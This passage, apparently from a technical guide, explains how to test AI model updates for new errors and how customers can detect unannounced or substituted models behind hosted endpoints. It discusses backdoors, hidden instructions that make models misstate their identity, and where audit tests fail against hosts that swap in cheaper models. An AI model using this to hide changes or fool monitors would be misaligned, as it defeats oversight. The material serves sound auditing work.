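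A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the new version. The test starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least the tolerance margin, and the version passes only if the data rule this out. With *b* negative flips and *c* positive flips among *n* urgent letters, the estimated rise in the miss rate is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. The upper confidence bound on the rise, at 95% confidence, is approximately

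(*b* − *c*)/*n* + 1.645 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

The new version passes if this bound is below the margin, which the triage specification sets at 0.3 percentage points. These are three invented results:

| Urgent letters | Negative flips | Positive flips | Upper bound on the rise | Significant difference? | No worse, within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | 1 | 2.7 points | No | Not shown |
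| 2,550 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 points | No | Yes |
| 100,000 | 300 | 200 | 0.14 points | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the new version is almost certainly slightly worse, but by an amount that both sides have agreed to ignore. When there are only a few flips, the formula gives a rough approximation, so the hospital should use an exact method.

The test is *paired*, meaning that both versions label the same letters. Letters that both get right, or both miss, cancel out. If each version in the second row had missed 13 letters, treating the results as two separate samples would have given an upper bound of 0.33 points, and the new version would not have passed. Pairing also means the hospital needs fewer letters. If 0.2% of urgent letters flip in each direction, about 3,800 letters give an equally good new version a 90% chance of passing. If each version labelled different letters, the hospital would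 need about 9,500 per version.

Pairing also saves doctors' time. The hospital can run last year's 50,000 letters through both versions and ask doctors to read only those labelled differently, perhaps 400. This is enough to count the flips but not the urgent letters that both versions missed, so the hospital still needs its random samples to check the overall limit of 1%.

A version can pass this test with many flips, as long as they balance. If the hospital also cares about which patients the errors affect, it needs a separate limit on negative flips, like the one in the benefits screener's specification.

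### Early work on flips, 2019 to 2024

Early research on this problem focused on the people who use AI systems. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) describes how users learn over many interactions when to trust a system's recommendations. An update can make that knowledge wrong. If nurses have learned that the triage function is reliable on letters about chest pain, they will stop checking those letters, and a new version that handles them worse will do more harm than one that always handled them badly.

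Yan and colleagues measured this problem in image classifiers by comparing two copies of the same network, trained on the same pictures from different random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they classified 10.4% of pictures differently. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one copy with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of pictures without improving overall accuracy.

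*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) and *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found the same in language models. When Xie and colleagues changed only the random seed used to fine-tune BERT, its average accuracy at recognising paraphrases stayed at 86.03%, but 4.17% of the answers flipped from right to wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues fine-tuned successive versions of larger models for the same tasks. Moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy at choosing the best ending for a passage by only 0.2 points, while 10.3% of the answers flipped from right to wrong. Moving from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 raised accuracy on the same task from 32% to 70%, and only 2.5% of the answers flipped from right to wrong, but few of Phi 1's answers had been right to begin with.

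Echterhoff and colleagues also counted cases where a model replaced one wrong answer with a different wrong answer. These changes don't affect accuracy, but users may have learned to work around the old error. All these models are obsolete, and their flip rates are weak evidence about current ones.

### Separating real changes from noise

Most flip counts come from running each model once per case. If a model gets a case right in six runs out of ten, its result can flip from one run to the next even though the model hasn't changed. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts the *Reliable Change Index*, which is used in clinical psychology to judge whether a patient's score has moved by more than measurement error. The index is the change in the score divided by the standard error of the difference, and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. Cacioli treated each question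 as a patient. Four small models answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each, and a question's score was the share of correct answers.

| Update | Change in accuracy | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse | No reliable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +1.6 points | 11.0% | 10.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.8 points | 15.3% | 12.7% | 72.0% |

The losses varied by subject. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, while Qwen 3 got worse in law. Upgrading would have hurt a customer who used Llama 3.1 for physics or Qwen 3 for law, which is a good reason to report flips separately for each kind of case.

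Cacioli then compared the index with the usual single run at temperature 0, using the Llama models. Of the 329 questions that the single run flagged as changed, 83 (25%) showed no reliable change over ten samples. The single run also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had changed reliably.

These figures probably overstate how much of the change was real. For both updates, a shift of two correct answers in ten was enough to count as reliable. But if a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten answers from that same model will differ by two or more about half the time. The threshold is this low because Cacioli used one error estimate for all questions in a pair, including the many that the models always got right or always got wrong, whose scores hardly vary. Cacioli lists the single estimate as a limitation but considers it conservative. The paper also gives two different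 totals for Llama's changed questions, 426 and 591. The number of questions on which Qwen got worse was no higher than randomly shuffling the version labels could produce.

Many of the shifts were still far too large to be noise. Among the questions that changed reliably, the median shift was five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen. The method is sound if the tester separately estimates the noise for each case. For an ordinary letter, a fall from ten correct runs to nine means little, while a fall from ten to four is very unlikely to be chance.

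### Predicting which cases will flip

If the hospital could tell which letters a new version was likely to spoil, it could send them to a nurse or back to the old version. Sheng and Lu, in August 2026, tested whether signals available while a model is running can identify such cases. They studied five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and a sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, as an extreme case because the new model was so much stronger. All are open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones. The six benchmarks cover multiple-choice questions, maths and programming. Here are the flip rates on four of them, as a share of the cases the old model got right:

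| Update | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) | Programming (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 29.3% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 28.3% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 27.4% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 12.9% |

Average accuracy rose in 19 of these 20 comparisons. The multiple-choice rates are high partly because the models had to answer without reasoning first and were often wrong.

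The simplest signal is the new model's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Other signals compare the two versions, for example by measuring how differently they rate the same piece of text or how far apart their internal representations of it are. Sheng and Lu scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen case that stayed right. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

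No signal was best everywhere. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85, and most other signals added little. On the harder maths problems, comparing the two versions' probabilities for the new model's solution helped in three of the five updates. The same comparison often helped with code, where a program can look fluent and still fail its tests. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, confidence scored only 0.42 for the Gemma update, which is worse than guessing. But each update had only 10 to 17 flips on HumanEval, so the results there are uncertain. Combining several signals rarely did better than using the best one.

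One apparent exception is a measure of how far the two versions' answer probabilities differ, which scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on multiple-choice questions. These scores cover only cases the old model got right, where any change of answer is a negative flip by definition. The measure therefore detects that the answer changed, which the operator could see by comparing the answers.

Once the updated model is in use, nobody knows which cases the old model got right. When Sheng and Lu scored the signals on all cases, the scores for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence often marks questions that both versions get wrong, and sending those back to the old model does not correct them.

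Sheng and Lu then tried a *fallback*, which takes over from the new model when a check fails. They sent the 10% of cases with the highest risk scores to the old model.

| Update and task | Flips caught by comparing versions | Flips caught by confidence | Change in accuracy from comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, school maths | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, programming (MBPP) | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
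| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming (HumanEval) | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Only the Gemma case showed a clear gain, of three problems out of the benchmark's 164. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so an operator who had to choose them in advance might do worse.

Falling back to the old model also brings back its errors. In the opening example, sending a random 10% of cases to the old model would repair 30 negative flips and undo 50 corrections. A fallback improves accuracy only if the negative flips it repairs outnumber the corrections it undoes.

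The hospital has an easier option because its function mostly chooses between two labels. It can run both versions on every letter and have a nurse read each letter on which they disagree. Every flip from one label to the other is a disagreement, so the nurse will see them all. In the opening example, people would check 800 of the 10,000 cases, catching all 300 negative flips and keeping the 500 corrections. This method doesn't require access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of a hosted model usually can't see. However, the hospital must pay for two models, and the method works only until the supplier retires the old one.

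### Training the new model to keep correct answers

A developer can also reduce negative flips during training through *distillation*, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Ordinary distillation from the old model would also preserve its mistakes, so Yan and colleagues weighted the examples. They penalised the new model for departing from the old one's outputs, and in their main experiments the penalty was six times as large on examples the old model got right. Removing the penalty entirely from the other examples worked much less well.

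Echterhoff and colleagues trained a *compatibility adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to the new model. At each token of a training example, the method checks whether the adapted model's prediction is correct. If it is correct, training moves the adapted model towards the new version. Otherwise, training moves it towards the old version. Once trained, the adapter needs only the new model to run.

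The third method needs no extra training. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, fine-tuned a new model starting from the old one and then averaged the two sets of weights:

combined weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × new weight.

At α = 0 the result is the new model, and at α = 1 it is the old one. A developer can adjust α within minutes if users complain about new errors. The method depends on the two models being closely related. When Schumann and colleagues trained the new model separately from the old one, most averages of the two were much less accurate than either model.

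The table shows what each method achieved in a good case and a bad one. Flips are a share of all cases.

| Method and update | Flips, ordinary update | Flips with the method | Accuracy: old model, ordinary update, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, larger image model | 4.9% | 2.9% | 69.8%, 74.2%, 73.7% |
| Distillation, larger image model and more data | 3.6% | 2.3% | About 64.5%, 76.2%, 71.4% |
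| Adapter, Llama 1 to 2, choosing endings | 10.3% | 6.1% | 72.7%, 72.9%, 79.5% |
| Adapter, Phi 1 to 1.5, school maths | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.4%, 30.0%, 27.0% |
| Averaging, more data on banking questions | 3.0% | 0.8% | 82.8%, 86.2%, 85.5% |
| Averaging, one new category of news | 3.5% | 3.6% | 70.4%, 87.9%, 87.6% |

The effect on accuracy varies a great deal. Distillation lost about a tenth of the improvement in the first row and about 40% in the second. Averaging lost a fifth of the improvement on banking questions and removed nearly three quarters of the flips, but with a new category of news it lowered accuracy slightly without reducing flips. The adapter usually raised accuracy, perhaps because it combined information from both models. Distillation also raised average accuracy in Xie and colleagues' language tests, while cutting flips by about a third. The methods seem to do worst when the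 new model is far better than the old one. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the maths problems, so there were few correct answers to preserve.

All three methods need the models' weights. A hospital using a hosted model doesn't have these, so it can only ask the supplier to apply the methods. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that an adapter may carry over the old model's biases, but they did not test this.

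### Proving in advance that an update is safe

Training methods make flips less common but guarantee nothing about any particular update. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove that a model's average accuracy on a task it has already learned will stay at or above a set floor. The method calculates a range for each weight, and the ranges together form a "box" around the current weights. Accuracy stays at or above the floor as long as every weight is within its range.

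Suppose a toy version of the triage function calculates a score of *w*₁ × *chest pain* + *w*₂ × *age* and marks a letter urgent if the score is above 1. An urgent letter with chest pain of 1 and age of 0.5 scores 1.4 when the weights are 1.2 and 0.4. If each weight may move by up to 0.2 in either direction, the lowest possible score is 1.0 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1, so the letter stays urgent everywhere in the box. If each weight may move by up to 0.4, the lowest score is 0.8, and the method can't certify the letter. Repeating this for a sample of letters gives the certified accuracy, which is the share of letters whose classification is guaranteed to remain correct.

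The developer looks for the largest box that still meets the floor, because a larger box leaves more room to learn. During later training, the software moves any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest edge. The guarantee then holds for any data or training method, even if someone chose the data maliciously.

This method, too, limits how much the model can improve. In one hard test, a small network first learned to recognise one pair of handwritten digits, then had to learn another pair while keeping its weights inside the box. Its accuracy on the second pair was only 20%. When the researchers used some examples of the second pair to decide which weights could move, accuracy rose to 73%. This works only if the developer already has examples of what the model will need to learn next.

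The certified property is an average over inputs like those in the test sample. It doesn't cover new kinds of input, such as letters in shorthand, and it allows negative flips as long as the average stays above the floor. The certificate must also include an allowance for sampling error. With *N* cases and 95% confidence, this allowance is √(ln 20 / (2*N*)), or about 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 cases. To reduce it to the triage function's margin of 0.3 points, the hospital would need about 166,000 urgent letters, or 33 years' supply. A formula designed for rare errors would need fewer letters.

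Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested small models, or larger ones in which only a small part changed. Their network for handwritten digits had two small convolutional layers and a final layer. For photographs, they trained a larger network once and then updated only its final part. For text classification, they used unchanged models from OpenAI and other companies to turn each text into a list of numbers. The certificate covered only a single layer that used those numbers to sort texts into categories such as hateful and not hateful.

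Extending this method to a whole large language model would be hard. The calculation assumes the worst case at every layer, so the ranges widen as they pass through the network. In a deep network, the early layers can end up with almost no freedom to change. A language model also writes long answers, so somebody would first have to define a property of those answers that the method can calculate. And when a supplier replaces one model with another, the new weights are usually far from the old ones, or the new model has a different structure, so a guarantee for a box around the old weights doesn't cover the new model.

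The method could still suit part of a critical function. The hospital could use an unchanging open language model to turn each letter into numbers, and retrain only a small final layer when new kinds of letter arrive. The certificate would then cover all the weights that change, but edited instructions or a fault in the system that runs the model could still alter the labels.

### The regression suite

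For most functions, the practical safeguard is the regression suite. Xie and colleagues suggest using either the existing test data or a collection of critical use cases. A hospital needs both. It uses a random sample of past letters to get the counts for the non-inferiority test, and the 200 clearly urgent letters to check whether the new version makes an error that nobody would accept. The suite should also contain every confirmed error from everyday use, once doctors have agreed on the right label, and enough letters in each important format to detect a decline in any one of them.

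The hospital should also run the old version again on the day of the comparison, if it is still available. If the old version's results clearly differ from the baseline, the hospital needs to find out why before it blames the update.

The supplier or the hospital reruns the suite whenever either of them plans a change. How much of it to rerun depends on what the change could affect:

| Trigger | What to run |
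|---|---|
| New model version, or further fine-tuning | The whole suite on both versions |
| Edited instructions | The whole suite, since a short edit can affect every answer |
| New guideline or other document | Letters the document covers, the listed urgent letters and a random sample |
| Changed tool | Cases that use the tool, including some where it returns nothing |
| New hardware or numerical precision | The listed letters several times each, and a random sample |
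| Confirmed error in use | The new case and variants of it on the current version |

A test suite becomes less useful as incoming letters grow less like the ones in it and as the supplier learns to pass it. The hospital can replace part of the suite's random sample each quarter and run both versions of the model on the new letters, so each comparison stays fair.

### Staged release and rollback

If the new version passes the suite, the hospital can begin releasing it, but should do so in stages. If the function is a regulated medical device, the hospital may also need the regulator's permission, unless a plan authorised in advance already covers the change. In the first stage, as in the trial before acceptance, the new version labels live letters while the old version's labels still determine what happens to them. Doctors read the letters that the two versions label differently.

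Next, many software companies give the new version a small share of the work. In a hospital, this can reveal crashes, long delays and labels the software can't read, but it provides little evidence about missed patients. At 5% of letters, the new version would decide about 48 a week, of which about five would be urgent. Even if it missed 4% of urgent letters, the hospital would expect only one miss in five weeks. The evidence about missed patients therefore has to come from the suite and from running both versions side by side.

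For the benefits agency, splitting the work may also be unfair, because two people with identical applications could get different results on the same day. The agency would do better to run both versions on every application until it is ready to switch, and then move everyone at once.

A *rollback* returns the function to the previous version. The hospital should decide beforehand what will trigger one, because people who have spent months on an update tend to find reasons to wait. It could use rules like these:

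- If the new version marks any of the listed urgent letters routine, the hospital does not release it.
- If the non-inferiority test is inconclusive, the old version keeps deciding while the hospital collects more letters.
- If a doctor confirms after release that the new version missed an urgent letter that the old version marks correctly, the hospital rolls back while it investigates.

The third rule is strict, because even a better version will produce some negative flips. A hospital that keeps rolling back good updates could wait for a second such letter before it rolls one back, but it should decide this before the release.

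The old version must be ready to run with its own instructions, documents and settings, since it may behave differently with instructions written for the new one. The hospital should practise switching back. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025. If the hospital took as long, it would receive about 137 letters in that time, about 14 of them urgent, and nurses can read that many themselves.

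Restoring the old version doesn't correct the decisions the new one made. The hospital has to run every letter the new version marked routine through the old version, and have nurses read any that the old version marks urgent. The agency has to review the withdrawn screener's referrals and release any payments that were wrongly delayed. To find the affected cases, both need a record of which version handled each one.

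A hospital cannot return to an old model once the supplier has retired it, so a hospital with a pinned version should start testing the replacement as soon as the supplier announces the retirement date. If it waits until the last day to switch and the new version fails, its only fallback is to have nurses read every letter.

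## Detecting changes that nobody announced

The hospital can compare two versions of its triage function only if it knows that the function has changed. A host can change the model or the servers without telling anyone, and the hospital may find out only after the function misses an urgent case. To detect a change itself, the hospital can only send requests and compare the answers with ones it stored earlier. A regulator checking whether the function has changed since it was assessed is usually limited to the same method.

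It takes little work to detect that something has changed, because the test only compares old outputs with new ones and nobody has to know which are right. Detecting a change in a property that matters, such as the share of urgent letters marked routine, requires many more letters, and doctors must have labelled them.

### Comparing samples of text

A model's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so a test has to compare two collections of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, score how alike two answers are by counting the positions at which both have the same character. If the model is unchanged, an old answer should resemble a new one as much as it resembles another old one. The distance between the collections is

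average likeness among old answers + average likeness among new answers − 2 × average likeness between old and new.

If two old answers agree at 30 positions on average, two new answers also agree at 30, and an old and a new answer agree at only 24, the distance is 30 + 30 − 2 × 24 = 12. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the model has changed.

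With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had quantised or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their text). It also detected fine-tuning on computer code, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 *endpoints*, each one Llama model offered by one host, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had published, some by more than an entirely different model would have. But the size of the difference was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on programming tasks, so an alarm from this test doesn't mean that answers have got worse.

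A host can also easily notice the same prompt being sent ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the host, and the prompts can be ordinary users' questions. The tester runs a genuine copy of the model and collects 100 of its answers to each prompt. A formula scores every answer, including the host's, by how high its words stood in the genuine model's ranking of likely next words. If the host serves the same model, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 local scores. Over 100 prompts, the positions of the host's scores should therefore spread evenly, and a cluster at one end suggests a different model.

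Zhu and colleagues tried both tests on versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral stored at 4-bit precision and averaged the detection rates over every possible share of substituted answers. Their test detected the change 39% of the time for Gemma, 64% for Llama and 59% for Mistral, compared with 21%, 63% and 50% for model equality testing. Neither test was reliable for 8-bit versions. Zhu and colleagues' test also requires the model's weights, so it can't check a closed model.

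A test that compares characters can react to very small differences. In the same study, model equality testing flagged one host's Mistral model in every trial because the host left out the space at the start of each answer. Once the researchers put the space back, the detection rate fell to 21%.

### Tracking log probabilities

Output text shows only which tokens the software picked, but some hosts also return *log probabilities*, which show how close the other candidates came. A log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token, so a probability of 0.9 becomes about −0.11 and 0.1 becomes about −2.30. These hosts typically return the values for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, so even a one-word answer provides a good deal of information about the model.

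The values fluctuate slightly between identical requests, mostly because of batch effects, and a tester can't just check whether they are equal. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, treat each value as a noisy measurement and compare averages:

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
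2. Repeat this until there are two equally large sets of replies, one from before the date in question and one from after it.
3. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest value in that list, since its true value can't be higher.
4. For each token, calculate the average log probability in each set.
5. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, and average these differences over all tokens. Call the result *S*.
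6. Shuffle the replies into two random sets many times and recalculate *S*. If a value as large as the real one is rare, conclude that something has changed.

Suppose three tokens average −0.40, −1.60 and −2.30 in March and −0.45, −1.50 and −2.20 in October. The absolute differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10, so their mean, *S*, is about 0.083. If only 4 of 1,000 shuffles reach that value, chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the two months.

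To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. The score in the table, the AUC, is the chance that a test gives a higher reading on an altered model than on the original, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly sampling at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
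|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two scores overlap widely, so tracking's clear advantage over the algebra questions is its lower cost. Tracking did detect some much smaller changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, whereas the algebra questions needed about one in 16 and model equality testing needed half. Fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights was hard for every method to detect.

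The low cost made a large field study possible. Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each hour they compared the latest 24 replies with the previous 24. They counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A difference of 1.0 means the probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the rule will have missed subtle changes.

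The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints, which included a dated version of GPT-4o. This is mildly reassuring about pinned versions, but they watched those endpoints for a combined total of only 6.9 years. A true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year would be consistent with finding none in that time.

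No provider confirmed a change. The researchers wrote to some of them in June and July 2025 about changes they had suspected earlier. xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, so the causes remain unknown. At least one alarm probably came from a harmless change. On an endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change in the software that splits text into tokens.

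Many customers can't use the method, because only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a widely used gateway to hosted models, returned log probabilities. A host could also recognise the letter "x" and send back a stored reply. The method can also miss brief faults. When Anthropic began sending 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers in August 2025, a tester sampling once an hour would have had about an 18% chance of hitting a wrong server at least once in a day. One odd reply in 24 would barely change the average.

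### Border inputs

The same research group found a substitute for endpoints that return only text. At temperature 0, most prompts still get the same answer after a small change in the model. But if two tokens are almost exactly tied for the highest score, rounding determines which one is chosen, and the answer varies between requests. Even a tiny change in the weights then tends to break the tie, so that the model chooses the same token every time. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call prompts with such ties *border inputs*. They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the sensitivity of these prompts to small changes grows without limit, while that of ordinary prompts falls to zero.

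To find border inputs, the B3IT method sends many very short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then records 50 answers to each as the baseline. Each later check sends five border inputs three times each and compares the answers with the baseline. If both tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model repeats the same answer all three times for a given input a quarter of the time, and for all five inputs in only about one in 1,000 checks.

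B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative scored 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. A search of 131 commercial endpoints found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of them, depending on how hard the search was. An earlier trial checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes.

One of those eight has a documented cause. According to Together AI's public changelog, on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer who did not read the changelog would have kept using the old name and receiving answers from the new model.

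A hospital could build a similar check from its own letters. It would keep perhaps 20 borderline letters that the triage function marks urgent on about half of all runs, and resend them every week. This would test the whole function, including the instructions and documents that the integrator adds, which single-character prompts bypass by going straight to the model.

### Tests that a customer can repeat for years

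The false-alarm rate of all these tests, typically 5%, applies to a single test. If the hospital runs a 5% test every week and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Successive tests often share data, which lowers this chance, but not to an acceptable level. Li reran an ordinary 5% test on a rolling window of grades from an unchanged AI grader each time a new grade arrived, and 75% of the runs ended in a false alarm. When the grader did change, 16 of the test's 60 alarms came before the change.

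One remedy is to make each test stricter. If each weekly test uses a significance level of about 0.1%, the chance of a false alarm over 52 weeks stays below 5%, but the hospital has to decide in advance how often it will test and for how long. An *anytime-valid test* keeps its false-alarm rate no matter how often someone looks at the data or when they stop.

Such tests work like a series of bets. Suppose the function marks a certain borderline letter urgent on half of all runs. The hospital starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the function has started to favour "routine". It multiplies the stake by 1.5 each time the answer is "routine" and by 0.5 each time the answer is "urgent". If nothing has changed, these multipliers average out to 1, so the bet is fair. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, a stake in fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing to 20 times its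 starting size. The hospital can raise the alarm when the stake reaches 20, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% even if it checks after every run for ten years.

Eight "routine" answers in a row from the start would raise the stake to 25.6. If the function now says "routine" on 80% of runs, the alarm comes after about 17 runs on average. In exchange for this freedom, the test often needs more data than a fixed test of the right size would. If the function has started to favour "urgent" instead, this bet loses money, so the hospital should split its stake between a bet on "routine" and a bet on "urgent".

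### Behaviour shift auditing

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of betting to a property the tester chooses. In one of its scenarios, a regulator has certified a model and wants to know whether its behaviour has changed since, but can only send it requests.

For each prompt, the test compares an answer from the certified version with one from the current version. A program scores both answers between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic they are. A small neural network, trained only on earlier rounds, then bets on how the two versions' scores differ. The stake changes by a factor of

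(1 + φ(certified version's score) − φ(current version's score)) / exp(ε),

where φ is the network's output, always between −0.5 and 0.5, and ε is the tolerance. If the two versions behave alike, the φ terms cancel on average. Dividing by exp(ε) charges a small fee each round, so the stake tends to grow only if the difference is larger than the tolerance.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each along the way. With a tolerance of zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test flagged even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and flagged unchanged models less than 5% of the time.

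The researchers then chose a range of tolerances they considered reasonable. The lowest was 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and itself with different sampling settings. The highest was 0.076, the distance between Llama 3 and a version trained to refuse less. Five versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks all produced more toxic text than the original. The test flagged all five every time at low tolerances, but stopped flagging them as the tolerance rose.

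This way of choosing a tolerance is sensible, but the number is hard for a hospital or its supplier to interpret. It measures how well one network distinguishes two sets of scores, and nobody could say how many patients a distance of 0.01 represents. For a simple property, such as the share of urgent letters marked routine, the hospital can bet on the share directly and state its tolerance as 0.3 percentage points.

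The test also detects improvements. In another experiment, the researchers replaced Llama 3 with a model that translated much better, and nearly every run raised an alarm within 100 samples. Somebody therefore has to check after an alarm whether the scores rose or fell. The regulator also has to collect and store the certified version's answers at the outset, because the host may no longer offer that version when the audit begins.

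### When the two kinds of test disagree

Suppose the host moves the triage function to new chips. The log probabilities shift a little on every request, but the labels stay the same and the miss rate remains 0.5%. Log probability tracking raises an alarm, but a miss rate test does not.

Suppose fine-tuning causes the model to mark as routine every urgent letter that mentions a particular rare drug, and 1 urgent letter in 2,000 mentions it. The miss rate rises by 0.05 percentage points, well within the margin of 0.3. A test of the miss rate would correctly raise no alarm, but two or three more patients a year would wait. Labelling more letters would not help much, since a sample of 2,000 urgent letters has a 37% chance of containing none that mention the drug. Richter and colleagues state that their test is not designed for such isolated changes, including *backdoors*, which are harmful behaviours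 that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Log probability tracking is more likely to catch the problem here, because fine-tuning usually changes a model's answers well beyond the subject of the training examples. But it would miss the problem if the cause were a new guideline about that drug among the retrieved documents, because the prompt "x" would not retrieve that guideline.

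Average scores can also fail to show harm to a single group. Li simulated a mild decline in quality on only one topic. Separate tests for each topic detected it, but a test on the pooled scores never did, however many answers the monitor graded. The benefits agency should therefore test groups A and B separately. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, it would raise the alarm for either group only when that group's stake reaches 40, instead of 20.

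The hospital needs both kinds of test, and should respond to them differently. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their cheap test to trigger closer investigation. If it raises an alarm, the hospital should rerun the regression suite that day and ask the host what it did. The audit rights in the contract determine whether the host has to answer. If the suite finds nothing wrong, the hospital can record a new baseline for the log probabilities, but it should keep the original baseline for the miss rate.

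### Hosts that substitute cheaper models

A host may have a financial reason to hide a change, because it can charge for one model and answer with a cheaper one, either a different model or a lower-precision copy. *KBF* (2026) notes that customers of companies that resell access to other firms' models can't directly verify which model answers them.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined what an auditor could do about this, and most of the obvious methods failed:

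- **Asking the model what it is.** Models could often name their developer, but questions about their size or precision got reliable answers less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction could usually make them claim to be a different model.
- **Training a program to recognise a model's style.** Such programs can identify different models with about 98% accuracy, but they did no better than guessing between a model and its 8-bit copy.
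- **Running benchmarks.** The 8-bit copies scored almost the same. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its copy 77.8%. A host that recognises a well-known benchmark can also send those questions to the genuine model.
- **Model equality testing.** Its power was below 20% for 8-bit copies of the smaller models. It did better on 70-billion-parameter models when the copy answered every request, but when the copy answered only a fifth of them, the test detected it no more often than its false-alarm rate.

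Mixing is hard to detect because every answer is plausible by itself and most are genuine. Honest hosts make detection harder still, because they choose different temperatures, add default instructions and penalise repetition, usually without documenting it, and each choice shifts all the text they return. Auditors who ignore these shifts will wrongly flag honest hosts, but a test that allows for them can become too weak to catch dishonest ones.

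*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, showed the size of that loss. It adapted model equality testing and the rank-based test to tolerate a realistic range of honest settings. With 200 requests, neither adapted test could detect a host that substituted 10% of answers.

The paper's own method uses the fact that an honest setting makes all answers slightly more or less likely under the claimed model, while a substitute model adds a few very unlikely answers. The auditor scores each answer under a genuine copy of the claimed model and adjusts one temperature until the average score is zero, which removes most of the general shift. The auditor then counts the answers whose scores are still extreme. A host fails if it has more of these than honest settings would produce.

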